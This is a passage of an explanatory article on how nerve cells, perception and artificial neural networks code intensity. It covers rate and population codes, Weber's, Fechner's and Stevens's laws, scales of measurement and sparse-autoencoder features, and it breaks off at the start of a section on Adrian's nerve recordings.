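# How brains and artificial networks code intensity, and whether a graded signal represents a degree

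## What does it mean for a signal to code intensity?

People and animals perceive many things in degrees, such as the brightness of a light, the loudness of a sound or the severity of a pain. Intensity coding is the way a nervous system carries information about these degrees. It is a subject of both neuroscience and psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates sensations to the physical stimuli behind them. Researchers have recently asked whether artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also carry such information. For example, they ask whether anything inside a network changes when a text describes an agonising ache instead of a mild one. Brains and networks both contain signals that vary in strength, but it is difficult to say how the strength of such a signal relates to the intensity of the thing outside.

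### One sound, four quantities

Suppose a loudspeaker plays the same burst of noise three times, at 40, 60 and 80 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so each step of 20 decibels multiplies the sound wave's pressure by ten and its power by a hundred. According to *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, human hearing runs from 0 to about 120 decibels, a millionfold range in pressure and a trillionfold range in energy.

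Four things change as the bursts get louder. The first is the stimulus intensity, the physical level that a microphone can measure. The second is the loudness, or perceived intensity, which is how strong the noise seems to the listener. The third is the firing of nerve cells in the ear and brain. The fourth is the number the listener gives when an experimenter asks how loud the noise was. In everyday conditions all four rise together, so they are easy to confuse, but they do not rise in proportion to one another.

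The 80-decibel burst has a hundred times the pressure of the 40-decibel one, but it does not necessarily seem a hundred times as loud. The laws named after Ernst Weber and S. S. Stevens are attempts to relate physical intensity to perception. A fibre's firing rate can stay nearly constant while both level and loudness change. According to *Cochlear neuropathy and the coding of supra-threshold sound*, the most sensitive fibres of the auditory nerve respond to sounds near the limit of hearing, but their firing stops rising some 20 to 30 decibels above that threshold, while listeners can tell levels apart about equally well over a range of 100 decibels or more. All three bursts would therefore drive such a fibre at close to its top rate, although listeners would not confuse them.

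Listeners' ratings and comparisons of sounds are evidence of perceived intensity, but neither should be treated as perceived intensity itself. Two people to whom a noise seems equally loud may rate it 10 and 50 simply because they started from different numbers. Different tasks can also lead to different conclusions about the same listener. *The Dynamic Range Paradox* compares loudness with the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a sound's intensity that a listener can detect. Researchers usually assume that both depend on the same signal in the auditory nerve, yet beyond a certain level loudness keeps growing without a matching improvement in the ability to detect changes.

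### Firing more, or firing elsewhere

Nerve cells communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell's fibre. One cell's spikes are all much alike, so a louder sound can change their number and timing but does not make them bigger. *Fast Negative Feedback Enables Mammalian Auditory Nerve Fibers* describes how the ear converts sound into spikes. A hair cell, which picks up the vibration, releases a graded amount of chemical transmitter, and each of the roughly twenty nerve fibres connected to it turns this into a train of spikes, up to a maximum of about 300 per second. A cell's firing rate is the number of spikes in a period divided by the length of that period, so twelve spikes in a fifth of a second make a rate of 60 per second.

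The simplest way to signal a degree is a rate code, in which a cell fires more spikes when there is more of the quantity. Alternatively, different cells can fire most at different values, called their preferred values. One cell might fire most at 40 decibels and less at levels above or below that, while another does the same around 60, so the sound level can be read from which cells are firing most. This is a common form of population code, in which the pattern of activity across many units encodes the quantity.

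Suppose that there are three units, A, B and C. The rates below are made up.

| Sound level | Rate code: spikes per second in A, B, C | Preferred levels of 40, 60 and 80 dB: spikes per second in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20, 15, 10 | 50, 15, 2 |
| 60 dB | 40, 30, 20 | 15, 50, 15 |
| 80 dB | 60, 45, 30 | 2, 15, 50 |

Under the rate code, the level can be read from any single unit or from the total, which rises from 45 to 90 to 135. With preferred levels, the total can't distinguish the quietest burst from the loudest, because it is 67 for both and 80 for the middle one. One way to estimate the level is to average the three preferred levels, weighting each by its unit's rate. For the quietest burst this gives (50 × 40 + 15 × 60 + 2 × 80) ÷ 67, or about 46 decibels, and for the others 60 and about 74. These estimates are in the right order but bunch towards the middle because A and C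 each have a neighbour on one side only.

If every rate in the top row doubles while the sound stays the same, the rate code gives 40, 30, 20. That is exactly the pattern for 60 decibels, so the doubled signal indicates a louder sound. With preferred levels, doubling gives 100, 30, 4, but the weighted average is still 46, so the signal indicates the same level as before even though it is twice as strong.

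Some auditory cells fire faster as a sound gets louder, while others fire most at an intermediate level. Grimsley, Sanchez and Sivaramakrishnan (2013), in *Midbrain local circuits shape sound intensity codes*, recorded 109 single cells in the auditory midbrain of awake mice while they raised the level of a tone from 0 to 96 decibels. They classed 42% of the cells as monotonic, meaning that the firing rate kept rising or fell by less than a fifth at the top of the range. In another 14%, the rate climbed steeply and then flattened out, and in the remaining 44% it rose to a peak and declined. The firing rate of a single cell in that last group is an ambiguous signal of intensity, because the same rate can occur at two sound levels, one on either side of the peak.

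The balance between rate codes and preferred-value codes can also shift within one piece of tissue. In *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity*, Tobin, Sheth and colleagues (2024) played noise at seven levels to mice and recorded hundreds of cells at a time in the auditory cortex, using a protein whose glow tracks a cell's activity. They also used light to switch on one of two types of inhibitory cell. When they activated the type that contains the hormone somatostatin, the response depended more on which cells were active at each level. When they activated the other type, largely overlapping groups of cells responded to different levels, at different strengths. The two codes are thus better thought of as ends of a range than as rival theories.

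### Activation vectors and features

Tobin and colleagues compared responses to different levels by treating the activity of all the recorded cells as a vector, or list of numbers, and measuring the angles between vectors. These angles distinguish the two columns of made-up rates. In the rate-code column, the three vectors are multiples of one another, so they point the same way and differ only in length. In the other column, the vectors for 40 and 60 decibels are about 57 degrees apart, and those for 40 and 80 are about 81 degrees apart.

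Researchers describe artificial networks in the same terms. An artificial unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. It then passes on a single number and produces no spikes. A layer is a set of units working side by side, and the list of numbers it holds for one input is its activation vector. A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and has one activation vector at each layer for each of them.

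Single units in these networks are often hard to interpret, so much current work looks at directions instead. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) sets out the hypothesis behind this work, that an activation vector *x* is a weighted sum of feature vectors, *x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where each *v* is a direction of length one representing a feature and each *a* is the amount of that feature in the sum. There can be more features than units, provided few are present at once and their directions are nearly at right angles. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the literature has no agreed definition of "feature". Here it means a direction that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, and the feature activation is how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

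One finds that distance by multiplying the vector and the direction entry by entry and adding the products. The three rate-code vectors share a direction of roughly (0.74, 0.56, 0.37) and extend 27, 54 and 81 along it. A "sound level" feature in a network might look like this, although nothing guarantees it. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the coefficient *a* as the weight of a feature "or sometimes just presence or absence", and if it only marks presence, its size need not reflect degree.

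When researchers know which property they are looking for, they usually find its direction with a probe. They collect activation vectors for inputs whose property is known, fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the entries predicts the property, and test the result on new inputs. Success shows that a simple readout can recover the information. It shows less about how the network holds the information, or whether the network uses it. For example, a probe that subtracts A's rate from C's gets −48, 0 and 48 from the preferred-level column. This orders the bursts perfectly, although each unit in that column has its own preferred level and the three together fire no more for the loudest burst than for the quietest. Probes can also pick up spurious correlations, as Wattenberg and Viégas warn. If the texts about severe pain in the training set happen to be longer, a supposed probe for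 pain may be measuring length.

A sparse autoencoder learns directions without being given a property in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They trained the autoencoder, a separate network, on activation vectors from a middle layer of the model. Its encoder computes one number per candidate feature, *f* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* is a learned list of weights, *w*·*x* is the entry-by-entry product and sum just described, and *b* is a learned constant. Its decoder approximates the original vector by adding up feature directions in proportion to those numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero.

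They trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average piece of text, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Most features did not closely match any single unit. For 82% of those checked in the smallest autoencoder, no unit in earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages, including English.

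### When "twice as intense" makes sense

All of these signals are recorded as numbers, but whether arithmetic on those numbers means anything depends on the type of scale. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens and was prompted by a dispute over loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether sensation can be measured. According to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the 19 members finished as divided as they had begun. One held that a law relating sensation to stimulus has no meaning until someone can say what adding one sensation to another means.

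Stevens replied that there are several types of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as his example of mineral hardness, only the order matters, so the numbers can be replaced by any others that keep the same order. If a patient rates one pain 4 and another 8 on such a scale, the ratings show only that the second is worse. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity. Temperature in Celsius is of this type. Its zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "Twice" has a meaning only on a ratio scale, such as length or weight, where zero means none of the quantity and only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

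Stevens thought that loudness could be measured on a ratio scale. He built his sone scale by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones and assigning numbers to match. This method doesn't require adding sensations, and he argued that even weight could in principle be measured on a ratio scale without putting two weights in the same pan. His argument answers the objection about addition, but it leaves open whether a listener who says "twice as loud" is reporting a ratio between sensations or following a habit of using numbers.

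Sound pressure is on a ratio scale, but its decibel value is not, so 80 decibels is not twice 40 in any useful sense. Firing rate is also on a ratio scale, because a rate of zero means the cell fires no spikes. But when a cell goes from 20 to 40 spikes per second, only its firing rate has necessarily doubled. The sound may have become a hundred times as powerful, or may seem only a little louder.

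Feature activations need even more care because the encoder adds a constant, *b*. Suppose an encoder uses the direction of the rate-code vectors, with their distances of 27, 54 and 81, and a *b* of −20. The outputs are 7, 34 and 61. The order and the equal steps stay the same, but the second value is now almost five times the first instead of twice. Any input that extends less than 20 along the direction gives zero, so a zero need not mean that the property is absent. Without further evidence, the safe reading of a feature activation is ordinal, and even that assumes that it tracks a degree.

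### Strong signals and signals of something strong

The philosopher Corey Maley makes that assumption easier to see by comparing two thermometers. A digital thermometer shows twenty-nine degrees with the digits "2" and "9", while a mercury thermometer shows it by the height of a column. As the room warms, the mercury column gets taller, but nothing in the digital display grows, because one pattern of digits just replaces another. Maley counts firing rate as a signal of the mercury type when a higher rate stands for a louder sound.

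In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley offers roughly this definition: some property of the signal must specify the amount of the thing represented, and as that amount increases, the property must increase or stay level. It may stay level because resolution can be limited, as with a clock hand that moves once a second. Maley also treats cells with a preferred value as examples of rate coding, and the definition needs some care when applied to them. A cell that prefers 60 decibels fires more and then less as a sound gets louder, but its firing rate consistently increases as the sound gets closer to 60 decibels.

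A strong signal may represent something intense, or it may simply be strong. In speech, one can shout the word "faint" or whisper "unbearable", so the volume of the voice is separate from the degree the words describe. In a rate code, making the signal stronger changes the degree it indicates. Where units have preferred values, the signal can get stronger without changing that degree at all, as happened when doubling all the rates left the answer at 46 decibels. Maley's definition does not settle which signals represent anything, because he explicitly assumes that something is a representation and asks only what type it is. A puddle gets deeper the more it rains, but showing that its depth represents the rain requires a further argument.

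The same uncertainty applies to a feature in a language model that is more active on "excruciating" than on "sore". The network may have one feature for pain whose activation rises with severity. It may instead have separate features for mild and severe pain, in which case strong activation of the mild-pain feature would indicate mild pain. The size of the activation may also reflect something other than severity. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments, and they could not say why. They suggested three possible explanations, none of which would make activation a measure of a bridge's size: it may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, it may reflect how central an example the text is, or it may be partly due to an imperfection of the autoencoder.

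## How does perceived intensity grow with the strength of a stimulus?

Psychologists have studied how perceived intensity grows mainly by finding the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person notices, or by asking the person how strong each stimulus seems. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner concluded from experiments on small differences that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus's strength. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens concluded from people's ratings that it grows as a power of the stimulus's strength. Their disagreement is partly about what each kind of experiment measures.

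### Weber's law

Someone lifting a five-pound dumbbell will probably notice an extra two pounds, but might miss the same two pounds on a fifty-pound dumbbell (Simons Foundation, *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United*). The physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber described this pattern in 1834. In modern notation, Weber's law is Δ*S* = *kS*, where *S* is the starting level, Δ*S* is the just noticeable difference and *k* is the Weber fraction. If *k* is 0.1, a person needs one extra unit to notice a change from 10 and ten extra units to notice a change from 100.

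To measure a just noticeable difference, an experimenter repeatedly presents pairs of stimuli and asks which is greater. When the stimuli are almost equal, the answers are little better than guesses. The answers become more accurate as the difference increases, and the experimenter counts a difference as noticeable when accuracy reaches a chosen level, such as 75% correct. Choosing a higher level gives a larger Weber fraction.

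Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, points out that every quantity in Weber's law is physical. The person only reports whether two stimuli differ, so the law doesn't determine how strong either one seems. The law is also only approximate, because the Weber fraction often varies, particularly for faint stimuli. In experiments on sound intensity, the just noticeable difference, Δ*S*, typically grows as *S* to the power 0.8 or 0.9, so a tenfold increase in intensity makes it six to eight times larger instead of ten. Hearing researchers call this the "near miss" to Weber's law.

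### Fechner's logarithm

Fechner, a student of Weber's, wanted to measure sensation itself. On the standard account, he assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation, so one can measure a sensation by counting these steps. With a Weber fraction of 0.1, the steps up from 1 are 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, and after *n* steps the stimulus is 1.1 to the power *n*. Reaching 100 takes ln 100 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 steps. About 24 of these lead from 1 to 10 and another 24 from 10 to 100, so both tenfold increases should add the same amount of sensation.

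Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), put the argument in terms of very small changes. If d*S* is a small increase in the stimulus and dψ is the resulting increase in sensation, then dψ = *m* d*S*/*S*, where *m* is a constant that depends on the units. Adding up these increases gives ψ = *m* ln(*S*/*S*₀), where *S*₀ is the weakest stimulus that produces any sensation. He illustrated the result with a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11, 100 to 110 or 1,000 to 1,100 raises the base-ten logarithm by the same amount, about 0.0414. Adding 10 raises it by 0.301 when starting from 10, but by only 0.0043 when starting from 1,000. Below the threshold *S*₀ the formula gives negative values, which Fechner took to stand for unconscious sensations.

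Weber's law does not require each just noticeable difference to add the same amount to the sensation. Algom describes an alternative from the psychologist Gösta Ekman, in which each just noticeable difference raises the sensation by a constant fraction of its current strength. Suppose that each 10% increase in the stimulus makes the sensation 3.2% stronger. The 24 steps in a tenfold increase then make the sensation about 2.1 times as strong, whatever the starting intensity. Sensation therefore grows as a power function of the stimulus instead of a logarithm, even though the person's ability to tell stimuli apart is the same.

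Hearing research gives some reason to doubt that just noticeable differences are a fixed unit of sensation. Some people with inner ear damage can't hear faint sounds, but loud sounds seem about as loud to them as they do to other people, so loudness must grow unusually fast in between. If every just noticeable difference added the same amount of loudness, these listeners should notice unusually small changes in intensity over that range. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* (Zeng, 2020) reports that this prediction was false. It also compares a listener with normal hearing, who might have 100 discriminable steps, with the user of a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, who might have only 10. Loudness runs from soft to uncomfortable for both, so one step can't add the same amount of loudness for each of them, though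 the steps could still be equal within each listener.

Critics have also attacked Fechner's mathematics. Luce and Edwards showed in 1958 that his apparent move from finite steps to calculus contradicts the assumption of equal steps for most possible relations between *S* and Δ*S*. Weber's law is one of the exceptions, so the objection does not apply to his logarithmic law. According to Algom, Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) defend Fechner by arguing that his derivations relied on the more general principle that the ratio of two stimuli determines how different they seem, and not on just noticeable differences.

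### Stevens's power law

Stevens thought it better to ask people about magnitudes directly. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) describes this method, magnitude estimation. In one version, the experimenter presents a stimulus and assigns it a number, such as 10. Other stimuli follow in irregular order, and the person gives each one a number in proportion to how strong it seems, so a light that seems twice as bright as the first should get 20. In another version, people choose their own starting number. Stevens recommended taking the median of the answers, because there is no limit to how far an occasional person's answers may stray from the rest.

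The ratings are usually close to a power function, *R* = *AS*^β, where *R* is the rating, *S* is the strength of the stimulus, *A* depends on the range of numbers in use, and the exponent β describes how quickly the ratings grow. By 1958 Stevens had found this pattern for at least 16 kinds of stimulus. The exponents vary widely, and *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) gives 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for an electric shock to the fingertips. Ten times the luminance therefore makes the target look about 2.1 times as bright, while doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong.

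The table below adds some exponents from a list published by Appalachian State University.

| What people rate | Physical quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target 5° wide, in the dark | Luminance | 0.33 | 1.3 times |
| Brightness of a briefly flashed point | Luminance | 0.50 | 1.4 times |
| Loudness of a 3,000 Hz tone | Sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.6 times |
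| Length of a line | Length | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Saltiness | Concentration of salt | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Electric shock | Current | 3.5 | 11 times |

The exponent depends on which physical quantity is measured. Stevens gives about 0.3 for loudness as a function of sound power, roughly half the table's value of 0.67 for sound pressure, because power is proportional to the square of pressure. If the exponent of 0.67 also applied to bursts of noise, an 80-decibel burst would seem about 22 times as loud as a 40-decibel one, since its pressure is a hundred times as great.

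Each tenfold increase in a stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation under a logarithmic law, but multiplies the sensation by the same factor under a power law. An exponent of 0.33 gives brightnesses of about 2.1, 4.6 and 9.8 at luminances of 10, 100 and 1,000, if a light with a luminance of 1 has a brightness of 1, so each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. Stevens concluded that Fechner's logarithmic law was wrong because just noticeable steps are not subjectively equal. With the same exponent and a constant Weber fraction, a just noticeable step at a luminance of 100 adds about 4.6 times as much brightness as one at 1.

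### What do the numbers measure?

Algom objects that Stevens never justified treating ratings as measurements of sensation. The ratings support a law of sensation only if they are proportional to sensation.

People's ratings of brightness can follow a power law even if the sensation itself is logarithmic. Suppose Fechner was right, and each tenfold increase in luminance adds one unit of brightness. If people multiply their rating by 2.1 whenever something seems one unit brighter, their ratings will follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. The exponent then depends on both the sense of sight and how people use numbers, and the ratings alone can't separate the two.

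Researchers have disagreed sharply about which measurements to trust. Zeng recounts that Stevens compared studying discrimination to an engineer's talk about the scatter of dial settings. In 1988, Viemeister and Bacon suspected that loudness estimates depend strongly on factors outside the senses, and they did not try to relate those estimates to discrimination.

Stevens also had a method that didn't require observers to give numbers. The experimenter shows two lights, and the observer adjusts two sounds until the ratio of their loudness seems to match the ratio of the lights' brightness. Observers set the sounds to roughly the same physical ratio as the lights, as expected if brightness and loudness were power functions with similar exponents. But logarithmic functions could also produce this result if observers matched differences instead of ratios. If brightness is *a* ln *B* and loudness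 is *b* ln *L*, equal differences require *a* ln(*B*₁/*B*₂) = *b* ln(*L*₁/*L*₂), so one physical ratio is again a power of the other. Stevens himself cites evidence from W. R. Garner that observers may not be able to distinguish matching ratios from matching differences.

A more formal test is whether the order of instructions matters. If people can multiply a perceived intensity by a number, making a sound three times as loud and then twice as loud again should give the same result as doubling first and then tripling. *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* examines this property within and between loudness and brightness. It argues that people might be using one common scale for both senses even if the order matters, because they may start from different internal reference points. That defence is reasonable, but it makes a common scale harder to refute.

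According to *What are we estimating* (2016), power laws seem to fit data averaged over people better than data from individuals, so a group's smooth curve may not describe any of its members. Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981), in *A power law for perceived contrast in human vision*, noted that earlier magnitude-estimation studies had disagreed about the form of the function relating perceived contrast to physical contrast.

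The result also depends on the task. Suppose people see lights with luminances of 1 and 100 and adjust a third to seem halfway between them. The midpoint is 10 on Fechner's scale and about 22 on a power scale with an exponent of 0.33. Stevens found that for stimuli such as lights and sounds, people set the midpoint lower than their magnitude estimates predict, which shifts it toward Fechner's answer. Stevens regarded this shift as a bias in judging intervals.

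### Adding noise to the picture

Zhou and colleagues argue that Weber's law and Stevens's law can both be true of the same internal response, because discrimination and ratings depend on different properties of it. Their starting point is that the response to a stimulus varies from one presentation to the next. Let μ(*s*) be the average response to a stimulus of intensity *s*, which is the transducer function, and let σ(*s*) be the standard deviation, or typical size of the variation. A small increase in the stimulus shifts the average response by the size of the increase times the slope of the transducer function, μ′(*s*). People can notice the increase if this shift is large enough compared with the noise. Sensitivity is therefore

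*D*(*s*) = |μ′(*s*)| ÷ σ(*s*),

and the just noticeable difference is inversely proportional to it. Under Weber's law, sensitivity is proportional to 1/*s*.

Many combinations of slope and noise have this property. Zhou and colleagues give three examples. The average response can be logarithmic with constant noise, as in the usual reading of Fechner. It can be proportional to the stimulus, with noise that also grows in proportion. Or the response can be a spike count with Poisson noise, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average count, in which case the average must grow as the square of a logarithm. The table gives an example of each, with constants chosen so that the just noticeable difference is a tenth of the stimulus, assuming people notice any shift in the average response as large as the noise.

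| Average response | Average at *s* = 10 and 100 | Slope at 10 and 100 | Noise at 10 and 100 | Sensitivity at 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln *s*, constant noise | 2.3 and 4.6 | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| *s*, proportional noise | 10 and 100 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 0.1 |
| 25(ln *s*)², Poisson noise | 133 and 530 | 11.5 and 2.3 | 11.5 and 23 | 1 and 0.1 |

Between 10 and 100, the average response doubles in the top row, increases tenfold in the middle row and quadruples in the bottom row. An experiment on small differences would give the same results for all three rows. Any smoothly rising transducer function can produce the measured sensitivity if it is paired with the right pattern of noise, so Weber's law can't establish that sensation is logarithmic.

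Zhou and colleagues use ratings to decide between the possibilities, assuming that the average rating is proportional to the average internal response, μ(*s*). If ratings follow a power law, then μ(*s*) is proportional to *s*^β and its slope is proportional to *s*^(β−1). Weber's law requires the slope divided by the noise to be proportional to 1/*s*. The noise must then be proportional to *s* × *s*^(β−1) = *s*^β, and therefore to the average response.

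This works for any exponent. Suppose that people can just notice a 10% change in both luminance and electric current. With an exponent of 0.33, a 10% increase in luminance raises the average response by about 3%, so the noise must be about 3% of the average. With an exponent of 3.5, a 10% increase in current raises the average response by about 40%, so the noise must be about 40% of the average. Shocks can therefore seem to grow much faster than lights without being any easier to tell apart. Stevens raised the possibility in 1958 that the spread of responses grows in proportion to perceived magnitude, but he did not develop it into an explanation of discrimination.

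Fechner's logarithm may also describe some judgments. Under Weber's law, adding up sensitivity over the range between two stimuli always gives the logarithm of their ratio, whatever the transducer function. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people use this total when they compare clearly different stimuli, for example to find a midpoint, and the average response when they rate a single stimulus. This would explain why midpoints fall below the values ratings predict, although they acknowledge that the idea needs further testing.

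### How well the framework fits

Since neither Weber's law nor the power law holds exactly, Zhou and colleagues tested a more general model. They used published data on the sweetness of sucrose, the saltiness of sodium chloride, the loudness of white noise and of a 1,000 Hz tone, and the contrast of a striped pattern. For each attribute, they fitted a curve to the measured thresholds. They assumed a form of noise found in nerve cells, σ² = μ + *g*²μ², which resembles Poisson noise when responses are weak and has a standard deviation proportional to the mean when they are strong. The curve and the noise together determine the shape of the transducer function, which the team compared with people's average ratings.

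The curves matched the ratings well for all five attributes. Simpler assumptions about noise often fit worse. For example, purely proportional noise failed for contrast, and pure Poisson noise failed for saltiness. But besides using thresholds, Zhou and colleagues adjusted three numbers to fit the ratings: *g*, a constant from solving for the transducer function, and a scale factor for the range of ratings. With three adjustable numbers, a good fit to a smooth curve is only moderate evidence. Constant noise, which also had three, fit second best overall. The thresholds and ratings also came mostly from separate studies because, as Zhou told the Simons Foundation, researchers rarely look at the two kinds of data together.

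In *An internal representation of contrast based on magnitude estimation compatible with discrimination* (2024), Rodríguez Arribas, Linares and López-Moliner had the same five people rate the contrast of patterns and try to tell contrasts apart. They estimated the transducer function from the average of each person's ratings and the noise from the variability of those ratings, then calculated sensitivity from the two. At low contrasts, the calculated sensitivity departed from Weber's law in the same way as sensitivity measured in the discrimination task. A later preprint by the same group, *Magnitude estimation reveals Poisson-like noise underlying perception*, reports that ratings predict discrimination quantitatively. Predicting discrimination from ratings is a stricter test than adjusting the noise until the curves agree. The preprint also suggests that noise in contrast perception is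 closer to Poisson noise than to the proportional noise that would let Weber's law and a power law both hold.

Loudness ratings show the proportional pattern. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Green and Luce in which the standard deviation of people's ratings of a 1,000 Hz tone was a nearly constant fraction of the average over a wide range of levels. But a logarithmic response could also produce this pattern. If the internal response is ln *s* with constant noise, and people convert it into a number by multiplying repeatedly, as in the example of the lights, their average ratings will follow a power law and the spread of the ratings will be proportional to the average. The conversion does not change how well people can tell stimuli apart. The two accounts make the same predictions for discrimination, average ratings and the variability of ratings, so choosing between them requires other evidence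 about the internal response.

*Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* reaches a similarly cautious view about visual experiments in general, arguing that the relation between appearance and sensitivity is difficult to settle by experiment alone. It simulates observers whose transducer function and noise are known, and checks whether each experimental method recovers the right function.

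Zeng related loudness to discrimination in hearing using loudness matches rather than numerical ratings. Listeners matched a tone in quiet with a tone partly hidden by noise until the two seemed equally loud. Much as Ekman did, Zeng assumed that a relative change in loudness is proportional to a relative change in intensity, with a correction near threshold. From the matches and the just noticeable differences in quiet, he predicted the just noticeable differences in noise. The predictions followed the measured pattern after he adjusted for the smaller number of discriminable steps in noise, which he estimated from other data. They support a link between loudness and discrimination, although not the one Fechner proposed.

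### Why sensitivity might fall as stimuli grow

Weber's law describes how sensitivity changes, but not why. The efficient-coding hypothesis offers an explanation based on how often different stimuli occur. A nerve cell's firing rate has an upper limit, so if the noise is constant, the cell has a fixed number of distinguishable response levels. Reserving many of them for rare stimuli would be wasteful. The response carries the most information when it uses all the levels equally often, so the transducer function should be steepest where stimuli are most common. Wei and Stocker (2017), in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, state the general condition that sensitivity should be proportional to *p*(*s*), how often each value occurs.

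Suppose that *p*(*s*) is proportional to 1/*s* between 1 and 100. A value is then as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, so each interval should get half of the response range. With constant noise, the slope of the transducer function must be proportional to 1/*s*, and integrating the slope gives ln *s*. The just noticeable difference is inversely proportional to this slope, so it grows in proportion to *s*. A 1/*s* distribution therefore leads to both Fechner's logarithm and Weber's law. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, credit this result to Laughlin (1981) and to Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014).

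More generally, suppose that *p*(*s*) is proportional to *s*^(−α). With constant noise, the slope is also proportional to *s*^(−α), and for any α other than 1 the transducer function is

μ(*s*) = *A* *s*^(1−α) ÷ (1−α) + *c*,

where *A* and *c* are constants. If α is less than 1, this is a power function with exponent 1−α, apart from the added constant. An α of 0.67 gives the exponent of 0.33 for brightness. Values between 1 and 10 then make up about 32% of all those between 1 and 100, and get the same share of the response range.

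This derivation does not produce Weber's law and a power law at the same time. With α at 0.67, a tenfold increase in the stimulus makes the just noticeable difference only about 4.7 times larger. For sound intensity, where Δ*S* grows as *S* to the power 0.8 or 0.9, the formula gives a loudness exponent of 0.1 or 0.2, but Stevens found about 0.3. For electric shock, an exponent of 3.5 would require an α of −2.5. Strong shocks would then have to be far more common than weak ones, and it is hard to imagine an environment where they are.

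The problem comes from assuming constant noise. Matching sensitivity to frequency fixes only the ratio of slope to noise, so a 1/*s* distribution is compatible with any representation that yields Weber's law. If the noise grows in proportion to the average response, these representations include power functions with any exponent. Efficient coding can therefore explain why people are less sensitive to changes in strong stimuli, but without evidence about the noise, it can't determine how strong those stimuli seem.

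It is also not the only possible explanation of Weber's law. Algom suggests that the law may come from physics, because larger quantities tend to fluctuate more. One of his examples is the number of photons in a beam of light, whose variance is proportional to its average. But if the just noticeable difference followed the standard deviation of such fluctuations, it would grow as the square root of the stimulus, more slowly than Weber's law requires.

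Researchers can test efficient coding by changing which stimuli are common. In an experiment from *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people saw five red and five blue numbers, each for half a second, and chose the colour with the higher average. The numbers lay between 35 and 65 in one condition and between 10 and 90 in the other. People were less precise in the wider condition, as one would expect if they spread limited resources over the range they encountered. If they had only stretched a fixed response range over the wider interval, their imprecision would have been 2.7 times as large, in proportion to the interval's width. It grew by less, so the resources devoted to the task may also change.

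Wei and Stocker found a test that does not require measuring how common stimuli are. They assume that the brain also uses these frequencies when it interprets its own noisy signals, favouring values that occur often. From this they derive that perceptual bias, the average error in the value people perceive, should be proportional to the slope of the squared just noticeable difference. Under Weber's law, the squared difference is *k*²*s*² and its slope is 2*k*²*s*, so the bias should grow in proportion to the stimulus, and people should misjudge large and small values by the same percentage.

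Published data on the fineness of visual patterns and the rate at which they flicker fit this prediction, and data on lifted weights seem consistent with it. The relation also fits judgements of orientation. People judge angles most precisely near the vertical and horizontal and least precisely near the diagonals. Experiments have found zero bias at both, as the relation predicts. For visual speed, the bias is roughly proportional to the stimulus but has the opposite sign. Wei and Stocker suggest that people weigh errors about speed differently, because catching a moving object requires getting its speed exactly right. The theory allows for this, but the relation therefore predicts the shape of the bias more firmly than its direction. Wei and Stocker also expect the relation to fail when most of the uncertainty comes from the stimulus instead of the observer's nervous system. Few of their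 examples concern intensity in the sense of brightness or loudness, so the evidence that efficient coding shapes those scales is indirect.

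## How do nerve cells signal the brightness of a light and the loudness of a sound?

Psychologists infer the transducer function from people's answers, but physiologists can record from nerve cells directly. Since the 1920s they have compared a cell's firing with the strength of the stimulus. Firing usually increases with the stimulus, but in both vision and hearing, a single cell's response matches poorly with what people perceive. Much of the research is therefore about which combination of cells matches perception better.

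### Adrian's recordings

By the early twentieth century, physiologists suspected that each nerve fibre produces impulses of only one size. Keith Lucas had shown that a strip of muscle with few fibres contracts in sudden steps as the stimulus increases, and that there are never more steps than fibres. A whole nerve or muscle could therefore respond more strongly simply because more fibres were active. To find out what a single sensory fibre does, someone had to record signals of a few microvolts that last a few thousandths of a second.

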